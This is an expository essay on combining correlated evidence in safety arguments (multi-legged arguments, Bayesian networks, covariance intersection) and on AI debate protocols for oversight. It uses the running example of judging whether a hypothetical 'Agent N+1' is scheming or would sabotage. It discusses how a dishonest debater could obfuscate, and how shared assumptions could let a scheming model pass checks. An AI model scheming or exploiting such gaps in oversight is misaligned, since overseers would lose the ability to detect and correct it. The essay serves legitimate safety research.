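Verdicts usually still share something even when people vary the models, the evidence and the methods. How to combine them depends on whether you know what they share and how likely it is to fail, know only an upper limit on that chance, or know nothing about it.

### How much a second line of argument adds

The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two lines of argument, or "legs", each with its own evidence and assumptions, to support a claim about how rarely the software in its protection system would fail. This practice had little theory behind it when Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to work out how much confidence a second leg adds.

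In one of their examples, the claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, and the evidence is that it handled 4,603 test demands without a failure. This evidence justifies 99% confidence in the claim, assuming that the test demands are independent of one another and representative of those the system will receive in use.

Let *a* be the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumption is true, and *p* the probability that the assumption is false. Then

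$$P(\text{claim false}) \leq a(1-p) + p$$

The first term covers the case where the assumption is true but the claim is false anyway. The second cautiously counts the claim as false whenever the assumption is false. If *a* and *p* are both 1%, the doubt can be as high as 1.99%, about twice the doubt based on the test results alone. More tests would lower *a* but could not bring this limit below *p*.

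Now add a second leg with the same *a* and *p*, and let *r* be the probability that both assumptions are false. Suppose, again cautiously, that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. At least one leg has a true assumption with probability 1 − *r*, so the doubt is at most *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*. (Bloomfield and Littlewood introduce this formula for assumptions that can't both be true, which is inconsistent with the numbers they then use, but the formula doesn't need that condition.)

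If *a* and *p* are both 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. Two legs give:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

If you know only that *r* is at most 5%, you can still rely on 85.5%. If you know nothing about *r*, it could be as high as 10%, and the second leg may add nothing.

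These figures can't exceed 90% because of the assumption that two sound legs are no better than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic. A second leg of a different kind can also help more. For example, a proof that the software matches its specification rules out failures unless the specification is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, independent of the assumption behind the tests, the two legs together give 98.1%.

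Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that such assumptions are often independent. If engineers discovered that their tests didn't represent real use, they might reasonably wonder whether they had also misunderstood the system in other ways and got the specification wrong. Diversity has limits even in physics, where laboratories around the world check one another's work. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

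The ten papers about Agent N+1 belong in one leg because they all rely on the persona selection model. An eleventh paper of the same kind would lower *a* but leave *p* unchanged. The staged sabotage test could be a second leg. In that case, *r* would be the chance that both the persona selection model is false and a scheming model would have passed up the opportunity to sabotage.

### When good news lowers confidence

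In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to model a testing leg and a proof leg in more detail. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

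In their network, the specification is a parent of both the system's failure rate and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the system passed a test. The test results depend on the system and the oracle, and the proof result depends on the system and the specification. A wrong specification can therefore make both legs misleading, the proof directly and the tests through the oracle.

A second leg often reduces doubt considerably. In one example, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 1.4%.

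Dependence between the assumptions can matter much more than this. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong then too, the remaining doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a favourable result lowers confidence. In the example below, the claim is that the system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands:

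| | Without the proof | With a successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| After 10,006 tests with no failures | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Each leg is useful alone, but adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%, because a successful proof in this example is evidence that the specification is wrong. If the specification is correct, fewer than 1% of systems pass, since the proof catches almost every fault and few systems have none. Littlewood and Wright assume that every system passes if the specification is wrong. Success therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which makes the tests worthless too.

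Tests alone can have the same effect because, as with the Roman pot, a long run of good results can be better evidence that the test is broken than that the system is good. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8% by raising the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce these results, and they acknowledge that some of the numbers look unrealistic. The effect also depends on the claim. In their model, passing more tests can't lower confidence that the system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass.

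### A network for the ten papers

In a Bayesian network, a shared assumption is a common parent of everything that relies on it. A simple network for the ten papers has one variable for whether Agent N+1 is scheming, another for whether the persona selection model is true, and one for each paper's result. Arrows run from the first two variables to all ten results.

With the same numbers as before (even odds of scheming, a 20% chance that the persona selection model is false, and a probability of 0.3 or 0.9 that each paper is reassuring), the network has to consider four possibilities:

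| Is Agent N+1 scheming? | Persona selection model | Probability before | Chance of ten reassuring papers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | True | 40% | 34.9% | 66.7% |
| No | False | 10% | 34.9% | 16.7% |
| Yes | True | 40% | 0.0006% | 0.001% |
| Yes | False | 10% | 34.9% | 16.7% |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, scaled to add up to 100%. The probability of scheming is one in six, the same as the earlier formula gave. In the network, ten reassuring papers also raise the probability that the persona selection model is false from 20% to 33%, because a false framework would explain why even a scheming model looks safe.

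You can use the network to decide what to investigate next. An eleventh paper of the same kind would leave the probability of scheming at 16.7%. An experiment that tests for scheming without relying on the persona selection model would lower it to 2.0%, if the result is ten times as probable when Agent N+1 is not scheming. An experiment on the persona selection model itself would lower it to 2.4%, if the result is ten times as probable when that model is true.

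A network can also represent partial overlap. Suppose six papers rely on the persona selection model and the other four rely on a different assumption, which also has a 20% chance of being false. If the two assumptions fail independently, ten reassuring papers lower the probability of scheming to 4.0%. If both assumptions are false 12% of the time instead of 4%, the papers lower it to 10.8%. To represent this dependence, you could give the two assumptions a shared parent node, such as whether researchers understand the training process.

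The hard part is deciding what to put in the network. Littlewood and Wright needed 12 numbers for a network of six variables, even after several simplifications, and they warn against naively trusting the output of such networks. Leaving an assumption out of the network has the same effect as treating it as certain. The network could include the placeholder U, which stands for whatever all copies of Agent N take for granted, as another common parent.

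When a probability is hard to estimate, you can try a range of values. If the chance that the persona selection model is false is anywhere from 5% to 50%, the probability of scheming given the ten papers is between about 5% and 33%. That range is wide, but even its low end is far above the one in 59,000 you get by treating the papers as independent.

### Simpler rules for subclaims

Building a network for every step of a long argument would be a lot of work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend networks only for steps with complicated dependencies. For the rest, they offer simple rules for combining subclaims, the smaller claims that support a larger one. The right rule depends on how the subclaims are related.

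Suppose you want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes you 95% confident, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, makes you 90% confident. If the two methods miss problems independently, you can multiply the remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, so your confidence rises to 99.5%. But if static analysis might rule out only problems that testing has already ruled out, you keep the larger confidence, 95%.

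Other arguments divide a claim by hazard. Suppose that one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and all others for 10%. If you are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles them, you multiply each confidence by the corresponding share of the risk and add the results, which gives 90.5%.

When every subclaim has to hold and you don't know how the subclaims are related, you add their doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this rule to an example by Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer claims that it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), revise its safety case within five days (81%) and take the system offline within another day (56%). The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the rule guarantees no confidence in the overall claim.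 But each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying the confidences is correct and gives 21.8%.

The choice of rule makes a big difference. If you are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three subclaims, adding the doubts (10%, 15% and 20%) leaves 55% confidence in the main claim, while multiplying them leaves 99.7%.

### The best and worst cases

Two of these rules come from the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of events when you know the probability of each event but not how they are related. For two events with probabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂,

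$$\max(c_1, c_2) \leq P(\text{at least one}) \leq \min(1,\, c_1 + c_2)$$

$$\max(0,\, c_1 + c_2 - 1) \leq P(\text{both}) \leq \min(c_1, c_2)$$

Suppose two lines of argument each rule out 49% of the ways a claim could be false. Your confidence is 49% if they rule out the same ones and 98% if they don't overlap. Multiplying the doubts (51% × 51%) leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence, but you can't justify any particular figure between 49% and 98% without knowing the overlap.

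Unknown dependence does much less harm when every subclaim has to hold than when any one argument would be enough. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims and you are 99% confident in each. The conclusion then has at least a 90% chance of being true, however the subclaims are related. The chance is 90.4% if the subclaims are independent and 99% if they are either all true or all false. Shared assumptions can therefore help here, because they can make the failures coincide. When any one of ten arguments would be enough, a shared assumption does harm because it can make all ten fail together.

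### Where the simple rules go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of each step by their confidence in the conditions that make the step valid. If you are only 90% sure that testing and static analysis are sufficiently independent, the result of combining them falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. Oddly, this is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone.

The multiplication assumes zero confidence in the claim when the condition fails. That is reasonable if neither method would then support the claim. But if only independence is in doubt, testing still gives 95% confidence when independence fails, so overall confidence should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

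Multiplying doubts can also count your initial confidence more than once. Bloomfield and Rushby describe confidence as the share of possible problems that the evidence has ruled out. But for each piece of evidence, they recommend using the probability of the claim given that evidence, which includes your initial confidence. If ten judges start at even odds, learn nothing useful and all answer 50%, multiplying their doubts gives 99.9% confidence in the claim.

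You can avoid this by converting each verdict to a likelihood ratio, which is the judge's final odds divided by their starting odds. The ten uninformed judges then have ratios of 1, so they change nothing. You can multiply the ratios if the verdicts are conditionally independent, or use a network if they aren't.

Even keeping the larger of two confidences is not always cautious. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, but the tests and the proof together gave only 96.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby's account doesn't cover cases like this, because in it new evidence can rule out problems but can't make one more likely.

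### Combining numerical estimates

Some research outputs are estimates with error margins, such as two measurements of how often a monitoring program misses sabotage. Engineers face the same problem of unknown dependence when vehicles and ground stations exchange position estimates. After a few exchanges, it is hard to tell which sensor an estimate came from, so a vehicle may count one measurement twice. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) reviews covariance intersection, a widely used remedy that Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997.

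Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two estimates whose errors have variances *V*₁ and *V*₂. The reciprocal of a variance measures precision. If the errors are independent, the best combination has a precision equal to the sum of the two precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{w}{V_1} + \frac{1-w}{V_2}, \qquad x = V\left(\frac{w\,x_1}{V_1} + \frac{(1-w)\,x_2}{V_2}\right)$$

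You choose the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to make the result as precise as possible. The true variance of the combined estimate is then never greater than *V*, however the errors are correlated. The worst case is that the two errors always point the same way. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), the variance in that case is

$$V^2\left(\frac{w}{s_1} + \frac{1-w}{s_2}\right)^2 \leq V^2\left(\frac{w}{s_1^2} + \frac{1-w}{s_2^2}\right) = V$$

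The inequality holds because the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares.

For single numbers, this method keeps the more precise estimate. If both estimates have a variance of 1, the combined variance is also 1, whereas it could be 0.5 if their errors were independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this kind of gap as a result of not knowing the correlation, and therefore a reason to measure it.

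Covariance intersection is more useful when estimates have different strengths. Suppose one sensor locates a car with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. This is twice the 0.9 they would give if their errors were independent, but much better overall than either sensor alone. Combining two studies that each measure a different part of a problem well could help in the same way.

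If you can bound the correlation, you can claim more. The average of two estimates with variance 1 and a correlation of at most 0.5 has a variance of at most 0.75. Bounds are harder to use in more complicated cases. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) reports that methods for completely unknown correlation are mature, but those for partly known correlation are still an active area of research.

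The guarantee holds only if neither estimate's reported variance is too low. If two AI agents both leave the same bias out of their error margins, covariance intersection will not correct for it.

A rough equivalent for verdicts is to average the logarithms of their likelihood ratios instead of adding them. Ten papers that each have a ratio of 3 then count as one, which avoids counting the same evidence ten times. But averaging has no similar guarantee. In the earlier example where sound experiments often give false alarms, one reassuring paper has a ratio of 1.8, and averaging ten of them also gives 1.8, although their combined ratio is only 1.3.

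### Whether the numbers deserve trust

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in safety arguments and found examples where nine of them gave implausible results. Two of the other three lacked a worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and then alter. The evidence for the methods was also thin. Most proposals offered only an illustration that gave a reasonable answer. The exceptions included an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

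A common fault of these methods was that strong evidence on most points could hide a serious gap. If an argument covers 20 hazards and the evidence about one is very weak, the average over all 20 can still be high. With another method, Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%, but the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

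Results could also depend on how someone divides the argument. The average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If the first is split into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should calculate confidence only after checking that each subclaim is true and that the reasoning is sound. A very weak subclaim would fail this check however strong the others were. Their rules also multiply by confidence that the list of hazards is complete, so confidence in safety would fall to almost nothing if the list were almost certainly incomplete. They dismiss the splitting example as contrived, but a better answer is to weight subclaims by risk. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, its ten parts carry 5% each, and the result stays at 72.5%.

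This reply deals with the extreme examples, but it relies on people to judge whether each subclaim is true. For research on scheming, that judgment is fuzzy and hard to supervise. The reply also doesn't provide what Graydon and Holloway mainly demand, evidence that such methods give trustworthy results in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples, not an experiment, and they admit that the probabilities in their network example were "plucked from the air".

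Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

Comparing assumptions is probably the most defensible use of these calculations. Nobody can say whether the ten papers should leave a one in six or a one in five chance of scheming. But a reviewer can still reject a figure near one in 59,000, because it requires assuming a less than one in 10,000 chance that the persona selection model is false.

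### Which rule to use

The examples in this table are the ones worked out above, apart from the first, which is the case of two independent reviewers.

| What you know | How to combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on one claim are conditionally independent | Multiply the likelihood ratios | 3 and 3 give 9 |
| Two lines of argument rule out problems independently | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
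| One line of argument may rule out nothing new, but doesn't cast doubt on the other | Keep the larger confidence | 95% and 90% give 95% |
| Subclaims cover separate hazards | Weight each confidence by its share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80% give 90.5% |
| Every subclaim must hold, and each figure supposes that the earlier ones do | Multiply the confidences | 48%, 81% and 56% give 21.8% |
| Every subclaim must hold, and you don't know how they are related | Add the doubts | Ten subclaims at 99% give at least 90% |
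| Verdicts share an assumption whose probability you can estimate | Use a Bayesian network with the assumption as a common parent | Ten papers leave a one in six chance of scheming |
| You know only an upper limit on the chance that the assumptions of both legs fail | Use the limit as *r* in *a*(1 − *r*) + *r* | A limit of 5% gives at least 85.5% |
| Numerical estimates have an unknown correlation | Use covariance intersection | Variances of 1 and 1 give 1 |
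| Verdicts on one claim may share something you can't identify | Treat them as one leg and try a range of probabilities that it fails (no rule gives a guarantee) | A range of 5% to 50% leaves a 5% to 33% chance of scheming |

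## Debate protocols that break a claim into subclaims

Every rule in that table needs someone to decide how the verdicts are related, and a large body of AI-written research may be too much for any one person to judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to address this problem. Two AI systems argue about a claim and keep narrowing the dispute until a person can settle what remains. Training then rewards the system that the person judges to have won, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy.

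In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) imagine an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version works differently. A person can check which version is installed without reading the rest of the program, and that one verdict is used in place of verdicts on everything else.

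Breaking a claim into subclaims works only if an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show both debaters that she is wrong, but no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments.

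### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with this gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
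3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, allowing for how the earlier ones came out.
4. A random draw at Bob's probabilities decides each subclaim, and a fixed rule turns the results into an answer for the claim above. Alice gains points if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and otherwise loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the claim in dispute.
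6. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses points by comparison with Bob's probability for it.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 points if the draw makes the claim true and loses 0.3 if the draw makes it false. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30%, she breaks even on average. If they imply 60%, Bob has contradicted himself, and she gains 0.3 points on average. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when she catches Bob in a contradiction.

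Obfuscation no longer helps Alice much. If one of her 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice pursues is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, Bob can always limit a dishonest Alice's gains this way, using not much more computation than she does.

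### What stability requires

An honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only small errors in the probability of the main claim. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true is unstable. If they are all true but Bob gives each an independent 99% chance, the main claim seems to have only a 37% chance, and Alice can't point to any single estimate that is far off.

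The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. The July 2026 revision corrects this to marginal probabilities, which average over those answers. Under the revised definition, if each subclaim's marginal probability is off by at most *ε*, the probability of the main claim can be off by at most *ρε*, where *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is.

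The correction matters a great deal when errors coincide, because the original definition ruled out the kind of dependence that a shared assumption creates and the revised one allows it. Suppose all 99 papers on a topic support a claim, which counts as true if most of them do. Under the original definition, Bob gives each paper a 10% chance of being wrong whatever he has learned about the others, so a majority will almost never be wrong. Under the revised definition, 10% is only each paper's average chance of being wrong, so the errors may coincide and a majority could be wrong up to 19.8% of the time.

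If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may fail to win with it, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say that the protocol then gives no answer rather than a false one, and that it won't be very useful if this happens on a large share of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally proposed making arguments stable by voting. For each judgment that a person would have to make, you collect many pieces of evidence and accept the answer that most of them support. Their proof requires each piece to be very likely right whatever the others show. They warned that asking the human judges more questions can't verify this condition, because checking it requires knowing how the pieces of evidence are related. They left open how to find that out in general.

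Voting also makes dependence a safety problem. A lack of stability only makes the protocol less useful, but if the pieces of evidence aren't independent, the vote can give a false answer, for example when the same blind spot affects every piece. The July 2026 revision leaves out the section on independent evidence. It still uses a majority of studies, with two thirds in favour, as an example of a stable argument, but it doesn't discuss whether the studies are independent.

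### Checking one paper at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues simplify Bob's job further, so that he never has to work out which subclaims are false. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the process repeats until a person judges the last subclaim.

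In their example, an AI agent has done a social science project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them are and do. If there is no such majority, the true share is at most half, so she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. These make up at least a quarter of the papers she cites in support, so checking eleven of those at random would find a lie about 96% of the time.

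Now suppose she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single lie would change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him reject this argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if you changed all of them, would reverse the answer to the main claim. It resembles a defeating set, but contains subclaims instead of assumptions. To calculate the fractional block sensitivity, give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block *B* add up to at least 1, and make the total as small as possible:

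$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

Bob picks each subclaim with probability *t*<sub>i</sub>/*ρ*. If Alice's main claim is false and the rule is right, the subclaims she has lied about form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. With 99 papers, the results for different rules are:

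| Rule for accepting the claim | Papers that Alice says support it | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must support it | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A majority must support it | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A majority must support it | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority must support it | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| One is enough | 99 | 99 | 1 | 100% |

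The revised version of prover-estimator debate uses the same measure, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments. But Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every individual question instead of on average. In their protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

If the debate goes through *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>d</sup>. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Each debate needs only one human judgment. If Alice cited 99 papers or subclaims at every level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

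Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about people's judgments only by asking them questions. However a checker chooses its questions, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that it rarely looks at. To be right with probability 1 − *e*, it must ask at least (1 − 2*e*)*ρ*<sup>d</sup> questions, which is 58 for 95% reliability in this example. The number of questions in their protocol also grows with *ρ*<sup>d</sup>.

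This lower bound assumes that every branch of the argument ends in a different question. If all the branches end in the same question, one answer settles them all. A shared assumption that is stated explicitly in every branch can therefore make an argument easier to check.

Both papers prove theorems and report no experiments. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that this improvement has not carried over to cases where the gap in information was small or absent. Li and colleagues note that developers have trained models for mathematics with a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols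 of this kind in production.

### The ten papers in a debate

Suppose Alice claims that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and everyone has agreed to accept this if at least six of the ten papers are correct and support it. Alice says all ten meet both conditions. At least five would have to fall short for the claim to fail, so the fractional block sensitivity is only 2 and her argument easily passes Bob's test.

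If the persona selection model is false, what happens depends on what "correct" means. If it means that the experiment was sound and accurately reported, all ten subclaims could be true while Agent N+1 is scheming, so Bob would find no lie. The mistake would be in the rule that a majority of papers is enough, and both protocols assume that right answers to the subclaims give the right answer to the main claim.

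If "correct" instead means that the paper's interpretation is also right, then all ten subclaims are false, and a single check should expose Alice. But a person has to judge the paper that Bob picks, and someone who accepts the persona selection model would probably approve it. Both protocols use human judgment as the final standard, so they can't correct a mistake in the papers that the judges also make.

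The sensitivity test may even favour arguments with a shared assumption. Under a majority rule, it scores unanimous evidence better than divided evidence, and a false assumption that affects every paper can make the evidence unanimous.

Writing the assumption down would help a lot, because Bob would then check the most important question most often. Suppose the rule requires that the persona selection model be true and that six of the papers be correct. The sensitivity rises from 2 to 3, and Bob checks the persona selection model in a third of debates and each paper in one in fifteen.

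Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that the rule suits the claim, so a careful judge could reject the majority rule because the papers might share an assumption. But that judge would have to work out how the papers are related before the debate begins, and nobody had solved that problem for voting.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a decent safety case might combine debate with other independent arguments, such as experiments on a model's behaviour or studies of its internals. Debate as it stands would not establish that these arguments are independent.

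### Why dependent probabilities are hard to recombine

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols can't combine the answers to subtasks when those answers are probabilities that depend on one another. In most of these protocols, the subclaims form a deductive argument, so they are simple to combine, but an overall safety assessment has to combine uncertain evidence. Irving co-wrote both their paper and the one on prover-estimator debate, so this criticism comes partly from a designer of such protocols.

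This also holds for prover-estimator debate, even though Bob gives probabilities and can express how the subclaims are related. His probabilities describe uncertainty about answers that a person could eventually supply. Once every subclaim has its right answer, the rule leaves no uncertainty about the main claim. With the ten papers, by contrast, you could know that every experiment was sound and still think there was a one in six chance of scheming.

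One possible reply is to debate the probability. Alice might claim that, given the ten papers, there is less than a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, and defend this with a Bayesian network. The subclaims would be the numbers and arrows in the network, and the rest would be arithmetic. With the earlier numbers, her claim is true only if the persona selection model has less than a 25% chance of being false. The debaters would then be arguing about that chance, which is the right thing to debate, but a person would still have to judge it.

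Bowkis and colleagues point out that current debate protocols also assume a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about, for example, how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Splitting up the task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

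### An older version of the problem

Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem of correlated uncertainty to work on learning the prior, which Christiano proposed in 2020 and Irving and colleagues developed in 2022. Suppose you have a large collection of past forecasting questions with their outcomes, and you want to predict the answers to new kinds of questions. A neural network trained directly on the collection may generalise in ways no one would find reasonable. Christiano suggested searching for background material, *Z*, that people find plausible and that explains the past outcomes. *Z* might contain models of the world, assumptions and estimates.

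As *notes on learning the prior* explains, the best *Z* is the one that maximises

$$\log P(Z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

Here *P*(*Z*) is how plausible people find the background material *Z* before seeing the data, and each term in the sum measures how well *Z* predicts one outcome *y*<sub>i</sub> from the information *x*<sub>i</sub>. People can judge these terms one at a time. But adding them up is justified only if the outcomes are independent once *Z* is fixed, so *Z* has to contain whatever links the outcomes.

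The difficult part is then estimating *P*(*Z*). If *Z* is as long as a library, a person may need only a few pages to make one prediction, but the plausibility of *Z* depends on every page. Multiplying the plausibility of each page would treat the pages as independent. Judging a few pages together would be better, but it could miss dependence that appears only in larger groups, as in the coin example.

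Irving and colleagues thought *Z* would probably be something like neural network weights, which people can't read directly. In a later comment on the notes, Irving doubted that a model could convey its statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. He saw two remaining routes to safety. The resulting error might be smaller than the available safety margin, or developers might find a way to make the model act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

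The newer debate protocols don't solve this. When discussing voting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that AI systems could also debate how the pieces of evidence are related, but didn't work out a way to do it. They hoped later protocols might combine their method with a Bayesian approach.

### Tests, new protocols and condensed research

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can predict correlated events well. For example, an agent might estimate the chance that opinion polls in ten states will all be wrong in the same direction. Such tests could identify agents that treat related events as independent. Passing them would be weaker evidence about how well an agent judges the ten papers, because nobody has a record of how errors in research on scheming are correlated.

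They also want researchers to develop protocols designed for correlated evidence and compare them with existing ones. Researchers could do this without knowing the answers to open research questions by having non-experts use the protocols on tasks that experts can mark reliably. Researchers could also use research problems that people solved after the agent's training data ends.

Another approach is to reduce the amount of evidence to be combined. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a body of research into a few new outputs that are as informative as possible. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The condensed version would score higher the better those predictions were. People would then have less to check and fewer dependent results to recombine.

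However, this score rewards outputs that predict what the papers concluded, whether or not the conclusions are true. If all ten papers are wrong about Agent N+1, a condensed version that scores well will be wrong too. It might still show why, since one sentence about the persona selection model could help a reader predict all ten conclusions. But a copy of Agent N that already took the persona selection model for granted could make the same predictions without that sentence, so the condensed version might leave it out. A reader with different training would be more likely to need it.
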